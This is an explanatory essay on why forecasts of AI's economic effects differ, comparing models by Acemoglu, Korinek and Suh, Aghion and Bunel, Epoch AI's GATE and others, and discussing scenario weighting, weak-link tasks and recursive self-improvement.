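# How forecasts of AI's effect on society depend on the assumed path of AI progress and its probability

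## What does a forecast of AI's impact depend on?

Forecasts of the social impact of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how things such as economic growth, jobs, wages and safety will change as the technology develops. Economists, AI researchers, government agencies and AI companies all publish them. Each forecaster assumes a trajectory for AI, meaning the path its development takes over time, and has some idea of how probable that trajectory is. The forecaster also judges how AI would affect people if it developed that way. Many forecasters publish only the end result, so a reader comparing two results can easily miss that they are based on different assumptions about AI systems.

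Economists' estimates of AI's impact can differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), concluded that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP, the output an economy gets per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated an economy that ends up growing by 18% a year. The first figure is a rise in productivity over a decade and the second is a yearly growth rate of output, but this difference doesn't explain the gap, since ten years of 18% growth would make an economy about five times as large.

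Acemoglu used existing estimates of the share of work tasks that AI can affect and how much it reduces the cost of each. Korinek and Suh assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that humans can, will arrive within 20 years in their baseline case and within five in their aggressive case. They based this range on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. They also modeled a business-as-usual case, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and so never take over all of them. In that case, growth is about 2% a year, close to the rate in advanced countries over the past century.

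So the same model yields 2% or 18%, depending on the assumptions about AI used in it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and other groups. They compare Acemoglu, who is sceptical, with a more optimistic 2023 review of growth theory by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. The two sides agree on the theoretical mechanisms, but differ partly because they apply them to very different assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption. Even two people who picture exactly the same AI can disagree about what it would do to an economy.

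### Capability, diffusion and effect

Several steps separate a working AI system from a change in people's lives. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by firms, governments and households. The effect on society, such as a change in output, employment or security, comes mostly after diffusion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same division in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the research team then checked. They observe that AI researchers typically forecast capability while economists typically forecast economic change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

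Forecasters also have to estimate how long the gap will last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, according to Sarma and colleagues, who cite Paul David's 1990 paper on the dynamo and later work. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though trying out a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a claims department around one. Very capable AI might also help with its own deployment, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide.

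Some forecasters expect the stages to move at different speeds. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In its 2026 outlook, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) ties faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI.

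A forecast of social effects is also a forecast of everything those effects depend on, which Karger and colleagues regard as unavoidable. Suppose somebody predicts that AI will cut the number of insurance claims handlers by a third by 2035. This assumes that AI will be able to settle claims reliably and cheaply. It also assumes that insurers will have changed their systems and satisfied their regulators so that AI can do the work. Finally, it assumes that insurers will then cut staff rather than process more claims or move people to the disputed ones. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole prediction has a chance of about 34%. Somebody who rejects the prediction may doubt any of the three steps, and the overall probability doesn't show which.

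Forecasters dispute whether AI capability comes first and adoption follows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as the system itself. In their view, nobody will produce the strongest form of AGI in a laboratory, because building it requires feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace. Adoption would then contribute to capability as well as follow from it. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research, which could happen inside a few companies before most firms had changed anything. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article the two groups wrote together for Asterisk, sets out both positions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecaster who sets a date for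 AGI before considering adoption has left out one of the things that determines the date.

### Pace and kind of progress

Which abilities AI gains can matter as much as how fast it gains them, but people often describe a trajectory only by whether AGI comes soon or late.

Besides the three runs already described, Korinek and Suh simulated a "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, such as most cognitive work, but masters the long tail of remaining tasks only slowly. For the first few years, this economy would be hard to tell apart from the one in the aggressive AGI run. In both, automation outpaces the build-up of capital, labour stops being scarce, and wages collapse. Wages stay down in the AGI run because no task remains that only people can do. In the bout of automation, capital catches up, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, and wages start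 to rise again around year nine.

A forecast about AGI is unclear unless it defines the term, because definitions differ. A common economic definition, close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter, is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Korinek and Suh require "all" rather than "most". The weaker requirement leaves room for a tail of tasks that AI can't do, and such a tail supports wages in their simulation. The joint essay in Asterisk uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Other definitions depend on whether a system can pursue its own goals or carry out scientific research. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system might meet the economic definition and still lack the independence that worries safety researchers, and an AI well short of AGI could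 be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

Once they had agreed on a definition, the two camps in the Asterisk essay disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI will be developed and deployed within a decade, and how soon. Both accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks gradually and displaced workers probably able to move to other tasks. Both also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed that soon.

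### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible trajectory, with or without a probability attached. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth figure belongs to a scenario. They worked out what would follow if full automation arrived on a given schedule, but did not assign a probability to that schedule, so the figure is not their prediction for the economy.

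*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which strong AGI arrives in 2027, though three of its authors thought a later arrival more likely than not. When it came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for that event. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland explained that the timeline had matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to come true, but said that a specific path, even an improbable one, lets people work through how events might fit together.

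Turning a set of scenarios into a forecast requires scenario probabilities, the chances that each scenario will be the one that best matches what happens. Researchers collect these from economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

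### Weighing the scenarios

A conditional forecast gives an outcome on the assumption that a particular scenario comes true: growth if AI progress is rapid, say. An unconditional forecast takes account of every scenario and its probability, and Karger and colleagues gloss it as "all-things-considered". One rule joins them. The expected outcome is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the outcome expected in it:

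E[Y] = P(S₁) × E[Y | S₁] + P(S₂) × E[Y | S₂] + … + P(Sₙ) × E[Y | Sₙ]

Here Y is the outcome, S₁ to Sₙ are the scenarios, and E[Y | S₁] is the outcome expected if S₁ comes true. The scenarios must not overlap and must together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to one.

In an invented example, AI progress could be slow or fast. In the slow scenario, which has an 80% chance, the economy grows by 2% a year. In the fast one, which has a 20% chance, it grows by 10%. The expected growth rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, which matches neither scenario. A finance ministry that planned for 3.6% growth would expect far too much in the slow scenario and far too little in the fast one.

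That 3.6% is the mean, the average weighted by probability. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Here it is 2%, because the slow scenario has an 80% chance. The tail is the unlikely, extreme end of the range, here the 20% chance of 10% growth. The tail contributes 2.0 of the 3.6 points in the mean, but the median would be 2% whether growth in the fast scenario were 10% or 50%. Raising the chance of the fast scenario from 20% to 30% increases the mean to 4.4% and leaves the median at 2%. The median changes only when that chance passes 50%, and then it jumps to 10%.

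Different beliefs can produce the same mean forecast. A second forecaster could leave the chance of the fast scenario at 20%, expect 14% growth in it, and also arrive at 4.4%. A third could see a 40% chance of a milder boom with 6% growth and arrive at the first forecaster's 3.6%. To find out whether people disagree about the trajectory or about its consequences, a researcher has to ask separately for the probability of each scenario and the forecast conditional on it.

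A forecast also depends on whether one averages growth rates or the resulting sizes of the economy. Over 25 years, growth of 2% a year makes an economy 1.6 times as large, and growth of 10% makes it 10.8 times as large. With the same probabilities of 80% and 20%, the expected size is about 3.5 times today's. An economy that grew steadily at the average rate of 3.6% would reach only 2.4 times today's size. Averaging the growth rates hides the effect of compounding, which makes the less likely 10% scenario count for more of the expected size the further ahead one looks.

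The rule holds for means, but surveys often ask for medians, which do not combine in this way. In the invented case, a respondent could consistently report an unconditional median of 2% and a conditional forecast of 10% for the fast scenario. A respondent whose unconditional median is close to the historical trend may therefore still expect an upheaval if AI advances quickly, as long as they think a quick advance is the less likely case.

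The rule also applies to the probability of an event, where published work can confuse conditional and unconditional estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even, where explosive growth means world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. As written, this is the probability that the AI arrives and the growth follows. Karger and colleagues, summarising the same work, instead give roughly 50% as the chance of explosive growth if AI able to replace human labour broadly is developed. If such AI had, say, an 80% chance of arriving, and explosive growth could not happen without it, the conditional 50% would come to only 40% overall.

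The uncertainty in a conditional forecast depends on what the scenario specifies. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described AI capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay adoption. A growth forecast under one of those scenarios therefore still includes all of the respondent's uncertainty about adoption, as well as uncertainty about how AI affects an economy once firms use it. If the scenarios had also specified how widely firms use AI, some of that uncertainty would have moved into the scenario probabilities.

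## Why do estimates of AI's economic effect differ so widely?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth. The lowest, Acemoglu's, is 0.07 percentage points. The highest, from a model built by the research group Epoch AI, is 30 points. Korinek and Suh's estimate is 18 points, and the others all lie between 0.1 and 3.

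The 14 estimates are not independent. Seven use Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. Another comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who took a productivity gain of 1.5 points a year from earlier work by Goldman Sachs and others, then calculated its effect on output and inflation. The estimates also measure different things. Some are for TFP, and others are for output per worker or GDP. Korinek and Suh's 18% is a total growth rate, 16 points above their business-as-usual case.

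Comparing estimates that cover different periods can make them look much closer than they are. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates at 25-fold, which is the ratio of Korinek's 18% a year to Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years. If both are expressed per year, the difference is more than 200-fold.

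### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, when an activity gets cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the activity's share of GDP times the percentage fall in its cost. If an activity makes up 5% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

In two steps, he worked out how much of GDP AI will affect. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning those that AI could largely do, account for about 20% of GDP. Firms won't find it profitable to use AI for all of them, so he multiplied by 23%, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour is 57% of the total cost, so the total falls by about 15%. Multiplying everything together gives:

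0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The figure was 0.71% in his 2024 working paper and 0.66% in the published version. He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53% because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, such as diagnosing the cause of a patient's cough, because they depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

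The inputs are based on AI as it was in about 2023. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who studied which tasks large language models such as GPT-4 could do. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated what computer vision (AI that interprets images) would cost US firms at the prices of the time. The 27% is the average of two experimental results. In one experiment, people doing basic professional writing with ChatGPT-3.5 worked 40% faster, and in the other, customer service agents with an AI assistant got 14% more done.

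Acemoglu's calculation covers ten years but assumes that AI doesn't get better or cheaper in that time. Firms only adopt existing AI where it is profitable. He also counted only cost savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ways AI could have them. This is a good reason not to use his 0.66% figure as a forecast of AI's total effect by the mid-2030s, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic for the tasks he did count.

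### Other numbers in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's result.

They took the 60% exposure from a study that rates jobs by the abilities they require, while Acemoglu's source rates individual tasks. The study gave a share of tasks, and they assumed that the share of GDP would be similar. They based the 50% on the same computer vision study as Acemoglu, but let computing costs fall by 22% a year, in line with recent experience. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after ten years. They reached the 40% saving by adding a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI tool, and by using the 25% gain that customer service agents reached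 after a few months instead of the 14% gain from the first month.

Only the falling cost of computing is an assumption about how AI will develop. Adding it alone to Acemoglu's calculation would raise his estimate from 0.7% to 1.5%. The different exposure measure triples the result, and the choice of experiments multiplies it by a further 1.5. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from measuring the AI that existed when both papers were written in different ways.

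Aghion and Bunel also tried the lowest and highest values they found credible for each input. The lowest values gave 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's estimate, and the highest gave 1.24. At the high end, computing costs halve every year and 80% of exposed tasks become worth automating.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, found that 40% of GDP is exposed to AI, twice the figure Acemoglu got from the same data. The data came from Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do well and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90% scored 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do 50% of the task. Since he counted a task as exposed only if AI could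 do more than half of it, he left out the whole category. Arnon included it with a weight of 70%. He also gave more weight than Acemoglu to tasks of which AI could do 90% to 99%.

Arnon's estimate assumes some progress in AI, with labour savings rising from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and the share of GDP that AI affects rising from just under 10% to about 15%. He bases the adoption curve on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing, which 40% to 50% of workers were using within a decade of their launch. On these assumptions, AI adds only 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, about 0.2 at the peak in 2032, and less than 0.04 in the long run. Productivity is 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI, and 3.7% higher by 2075. Most of the gain is a one-time rise in the level of output, which takes decades to arrive.

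Economists at the OECD extended the formula to an economy with many sectors. They allowed for industries to pass cheaper inputs on to one another, and for spending to shift towards industries that AI helps less. Their first version, in 2024, assumed that AI cuts costs by about 30% on the tasks it helps with, and put the gain in US TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. The later version, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9. A related OECD paper gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries that are highly exposed to AI, such as the US and the UK, but for growth in output per worker, which usually rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment.

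Cunningham lists two more uses of the formula, both for Europe. A paper for the European Central Bank estimated a gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year for the euro area. Economists at the International Monetary Fund started from Acemoglu's values for exposure, profitability and labour savings, but looked five years ahead instead of ten. They expect a total gain of about 1%, or 0.2 percentage points a year. Their total is similar to Acemoglu's, but the gain per year is much larger because it arrives in half the time.

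Evidence on how people use AI can raise the estimate again. Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on records of how people use the company's Claude models, puts AI's contribution at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, compares this with Acemoglu's estimate and notes that both use the same accounting framework. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the savings may be smaller on the average task exposed to AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells Claude.

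Some estimates are based on past trends instead of a description of what AI can do. Aghion and Bunel estimated AI's effect if it matched earlier technological waves. A repeat of the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and a repeat of electrification in 1920s Europe would add 1.3. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London works from trends in investment in software and other intangible assets. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year for US labour productivity and about 0.3 for Europe, according to a notice of one of his talks, MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*. Both methods still require assuming that AI will resemble what came before.

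The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is near the bottom of the range. Its growth forecast for 2026 to 2036 includes a productivity boost of 0.1 percentage points from AI, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. CBO (2026) expects real GDP to grow by 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, with lower immigration offsetting some of the gains from AI and investment.

### When AI can do every task

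Acemoglu separates easy tasks from hard ones and expects AI to have little effect on the hard ones over the ten years his forecast covers. Korinek and Suh put all tasks on one scale of complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. A rising threshold marks the most complex task that machines can do. According to AI Frontiers, the disagreement is about whether hard tasks are a barrier to AI or just lie further along a continuum.

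In all of Korinek and Suh's cases, the complexity of the tasks machines can do rises exponentially, as computing power has. Korinek's summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), explains that the cases differ mainly in how complex human work is. If there are always some more complex tasks left, machines never automate all work. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, because the brain's computing power is finite, machines reach it on a definite date. Two people could agree about the growth of computing and still disagree about whether full automation is 20 years away or will never come.

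Machines can do tasks below the threshold as well as people can, and only people can do those above it. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another. While everyone works on tasks that machines can't do, labour is scarce and wages are well above what a machine earns. As the threshold rises, people crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually those tasks can't employ everyone, and some people have to do work that machines can also do. Wages then fall to what a machine earns. A calculation using Korinek and Suh's starting values shows this happening once machines can do about 82% of tasks, if the capital stock doesn't change. The wage drops to a little over a third of its starting level.

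More capital delays the fall in wages, because labor stays scarce only while machines are plentiful. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment. They calculate the thresholds for an economy that always has harder tasks left to automate. With their parameters, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse.

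Their business-as-usual case, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, is far below these limits, and wages rise roughly in step with output. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. The 18% growth rate in both cases comes from this formula:

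long-run growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Here A is the amount a unit of capital produces in a year when it no longer needs workers, ρ is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η is how strongly people want to keep consumption steady over time. The speed of AI progress isn't in the formula. It determines when the boom starts, while the boom's size depends on how productive machines are and how much people save. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8% instead of 18%, so an economist could accept full automation within five years and still reject the 18% estimate.

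Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the development of AI itself. Korinek and Suh's main model assumes that the threshold rises, whereas in GATE the rise depends on investment. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running it provides more "digital workers" to do them. The extra output pays for further investment. The model assumes that a single planner decides how much to invest in order to maximize people's consumption over time. In the standard version, this planner knows how AI will develop.

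With its default settings, Epoch AI's model has the world economy eventually growing by about 30% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% when it has automated between 50% and 70%. They helped build the model, and they call its default growth rate of 23% for 2027 "extremely unlikely". They also found that the model has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, whereas OpenAI's Stargate project was a commitment of $500 billion. They list possible reasons for the difference, such as expected regulation and AI companies capturing only part of the benefits, but they aren't sure which matters most. They still think the difference is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though it could equally be evidence that the model leaves out something investors can see.

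Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles to growth to the GATE model: AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who aren't sure that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. Growth fell to 12% at the point where AI had automated 40% of tasks, but still passed 30% around full automation. They took this as a reason to doubt anyone who is confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. Their test covers only the obstacles they added. GATE still leaves out regulation and the need for robots, and a reader commenting on the essay *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that it has only one consumer good, so slow progress in some products can't hold back the rest.

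When Epoch AI announced its model *GATE* (2025), it stated the assumption that matters most, that any task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation, and advised against treating the results as precise predictions. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, says in a statement quoted by Cunningham that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. He thinks some reasonable settings produce it, but he expects such growth to take longer and allows that the model may be wrong. Cunningham nevertheless lists GATE's 30% in the same column as CBO-style projections that their authors do expect to come true.

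| Estimate | What AI can do | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | Systems of about 2023, with no improvement | 10 years | TFP 0.66% higher in total |
| Aghion and Bunel, using Acemoglu's formula | Existing tools, with computing costs falling 22% a year | 10 years | TFP growth 0.68 points a year higher (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
| Arnon | Generative AI whose labour savings rise from 25% to 40% | To 2075 | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 |
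| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | Tools that make exposed tasks cheaper | 10 years | TFP growth 0.3 to 0.9 points a year higher |
| CBO, as reported by AEI | Generative AI that spreads gradually | 2026 to 2036 | Productivity boost of 0.1 points |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Open-ended | Growth of about 2% a year; wages rise |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Every task | 20 years to full automation | Growth reaches 18% a year; wages rise slightly, then collapse |
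| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI | Every task | 5 years to full automation | Growth reaches 18% a year, sooner; wages collapse after about 3 years |
| *GATE*, default settings | Every task, given enough compute | About 10 years | Growth of about 30% a year |

### Matching the assumptions

Estimates that use Acemoglu's formula differ only when their inputs differ. But no inputs could raise its result from his 0.07 points to Korinek and Suh's 18%. Even if AI could do every task for free and every firm found it worth using, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. This isn't a forecast of full automation, because the formula is based on Hulten's theorem, which is only reliable for small changes. It shows, however, that estimates depend on the choice of model as well as the assumption about AI.

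If AI progress is slow, the models give similar results. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case, only people do about 39% of all tasks at the start, and machines take over 1% of those each year. After ten years, machines have taken over nearly 4% of all tasks, which is close to the 4.6% of GDP that AI affects in Acemoglu's calculation. Neither model predicts growth noticeably different from normal.

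Even here, the same amount of automation has a much larger effect in Korinek and Suh's main model than in Acemoglu's. Automation is the only source of progress in Korinek and Suh's model, so it has to produce all of the 2% growth. It can do so because their starting values imply that a machine does a newly automated task almost 90% more cheaply than a person, compared with 15% in Acemoglu's model. The two models' results differ little in the slow case, because Korinek and Suh chose their numbers to reproduce normal growth, but the gap becomes very large when automation speeds up.

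Aghion and Bunel assume that 60% of the economy is exposed to AI and that using AI is profitable in half of that share. AI therefore affects 30% of GDP in their main estimate, and it adds 0.68 percentage points to yearly growth. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI automates 30% of tasks. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore remains even when AI reaches about the same share of the economy.

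Some of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about the kind of AI. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI assists workers, saving 40% of the labour cost of a task while a person does the rest. In GATE, AI does the whole task, and the economy can keep adding digital workers by buying more chips. The people it replaces normally move to other tasks, so output rises there too. Two forecasters could therefore both say that AI will affect 30% of the economy, even though one expects an assistant and the other expects AI that works alone. Timing explains another part of the gap. In GATE, firms use AI as soon as it is capable and worth running, with no delay while they reorganise.

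Among models that assume full automation, the remaining gap is proportionally smaller but still large. Output doubles about every four years at Korinek and Suh's 18% annual growth, and in less than three at GATE's 30%. The rates differ largely because research in GATE can improve chips and algorithms, so each dollar buys more digital labour over time. In Korinek and Suh's main model, machines spread to new tasks and increase in number but don't become more productive. Both models make it similarly hard for plentiful tasks to make up for scarce ones, so that assumption doesn't explain the gap.

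Cunningham thinks that disagreement about the effects of AI comes mainly from disagreement about how fast it will progress. Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates fit this view fairly well, since they are close when progress is slow. The view fits less well when forecasts assume the same advanced AI. Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. In GATE, growth exceeds 30% by the time AI can do 70% of tasks. The scenario did not specify adoption, so the economists could allow for delays that GATE leaves out. A large part of this gap therefore comes from different assumptions about what happens after the AI exists.

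## What besides speed decides how much AI changes life?

Two AI trajectories can be equally fast and still change life by very different amounts if AI learns a wider range of work in one than in the other. Suppose that in both, AI goes from writing short programs to running large software projects alone within five years. In one of them, it also learns to care for patients and work on building sites. That trajectory might bring shorter hospital waits and cheaper houses, while the other would mostly bring better software.

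### The tasks left to people

A hospital that reads scans instantly still needs nurses. Economists call tasks complements when, as in Korinek and Suh's model, one can't easily make up for another. In the simplest case, output needs every task in fixed proportions and each task takes the same amount of working time. If AI automates a share s of the tasks and makes work on them A times as productive, output is multiplied by:

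Y = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

The denominator is the working time that one unit of output now takes, as a share of the time it took before. The automated tasks take s/A of the original time, and the rest still take 1 − s. If AI automates half the tasks and A is 10, the time falls to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original, and output rises to 1.8 times its earlier level. Even if the automated tasks took no time at all, output could at most double, because the other tasks would still take half the original time.

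| Share of tasks automated | Output if A = 10 | Output if A = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

AI that makes 80% of tasks ten times as productive therefore raises output more than AI that makes half of them a hundred times as productive. The formula assumes that people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If nobody could move, output wouldn't rise at all in this simple case, because the remaining tasks would get done no faster.

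Software now accounts for about 2% of US GDP, but very cheap software would also take over tasks that people do today, which would raise s as well as A. An unlimited free supply of software could therefore make the country more than 2% richer, which is roughly the limit the same reasoning gives if s stays at its current level.

Real economies are less rigid than the formula, since people can partly replace slow, expensive things with quick, cheap ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks must stay in fixed proportions. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity on half the tasks would raise output fourfold instead of twofold. Output still has a limit as long as the elasticity is below one. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy on this assumption and calls the scarce tasks "weak links".

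Jones and Tonetti estimated how productivity would have grown if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. They found that about 87% of the growth in private-sector total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. If that is right, most of the growth came from giving machines more kinds of work to do. The figure is rough because they identified the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

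In their simulations, automation and ideas each produce more of the other, but the weak links hold growth back for decades. Even if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would not explode until around 2060, when machines take over the last of those tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, calls much of his reasoning sensible and accepts that weak links matter, but predicts that automation will come sooner than any of his scenarios allow, so the weak links would hold growth back for less time.

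They may also protect wages while they last, as the remaining human tasks do in Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario. Jones (2025) gives radiologists as an example, though he qualifies this with "at least for a while".

Physical work may be one of the longest-lasting limits on AI's effects. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects very fast progress, but its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* acknowledges that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where somebody has to build robots and refit factories. If AI masters only cognitive work, it could therefore transform law and accounting while changing construction much less.

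Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent finding the compound and seven on trials and approval. AI that found compounds instantly would cut the total to seven years. It could also propose many more compounds, but testing each one would still require patients, staff and time. AI that predicted side effects well enough to prevent failed trials might do more for health, even if it was worse at chemistry.

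AI can do great harm without the broad abilities that most of its benefits require. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. His example is a criminal using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The AI wouldn't need to know how to run a bank or treat a patient. If AI progress is narrow, some of the worst dangers could therefore arrive well before most of the benefits.

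### When AI speeds up AI research

AI helps write the software that companies use to train its successors. If better AI finds better training methods, and these lead to still better AI, progress could speed up even if nobody added researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They show that it might not happen even if AI did all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their result challenges the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

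In their model, progress accelerates by itself if this product is greater than one:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because estimates suggest that both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

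They know least about the remaining term, the effect of capability on research effort, so they worked out how large it would have to be. To meet the condition, each extra ECI point must make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

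Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

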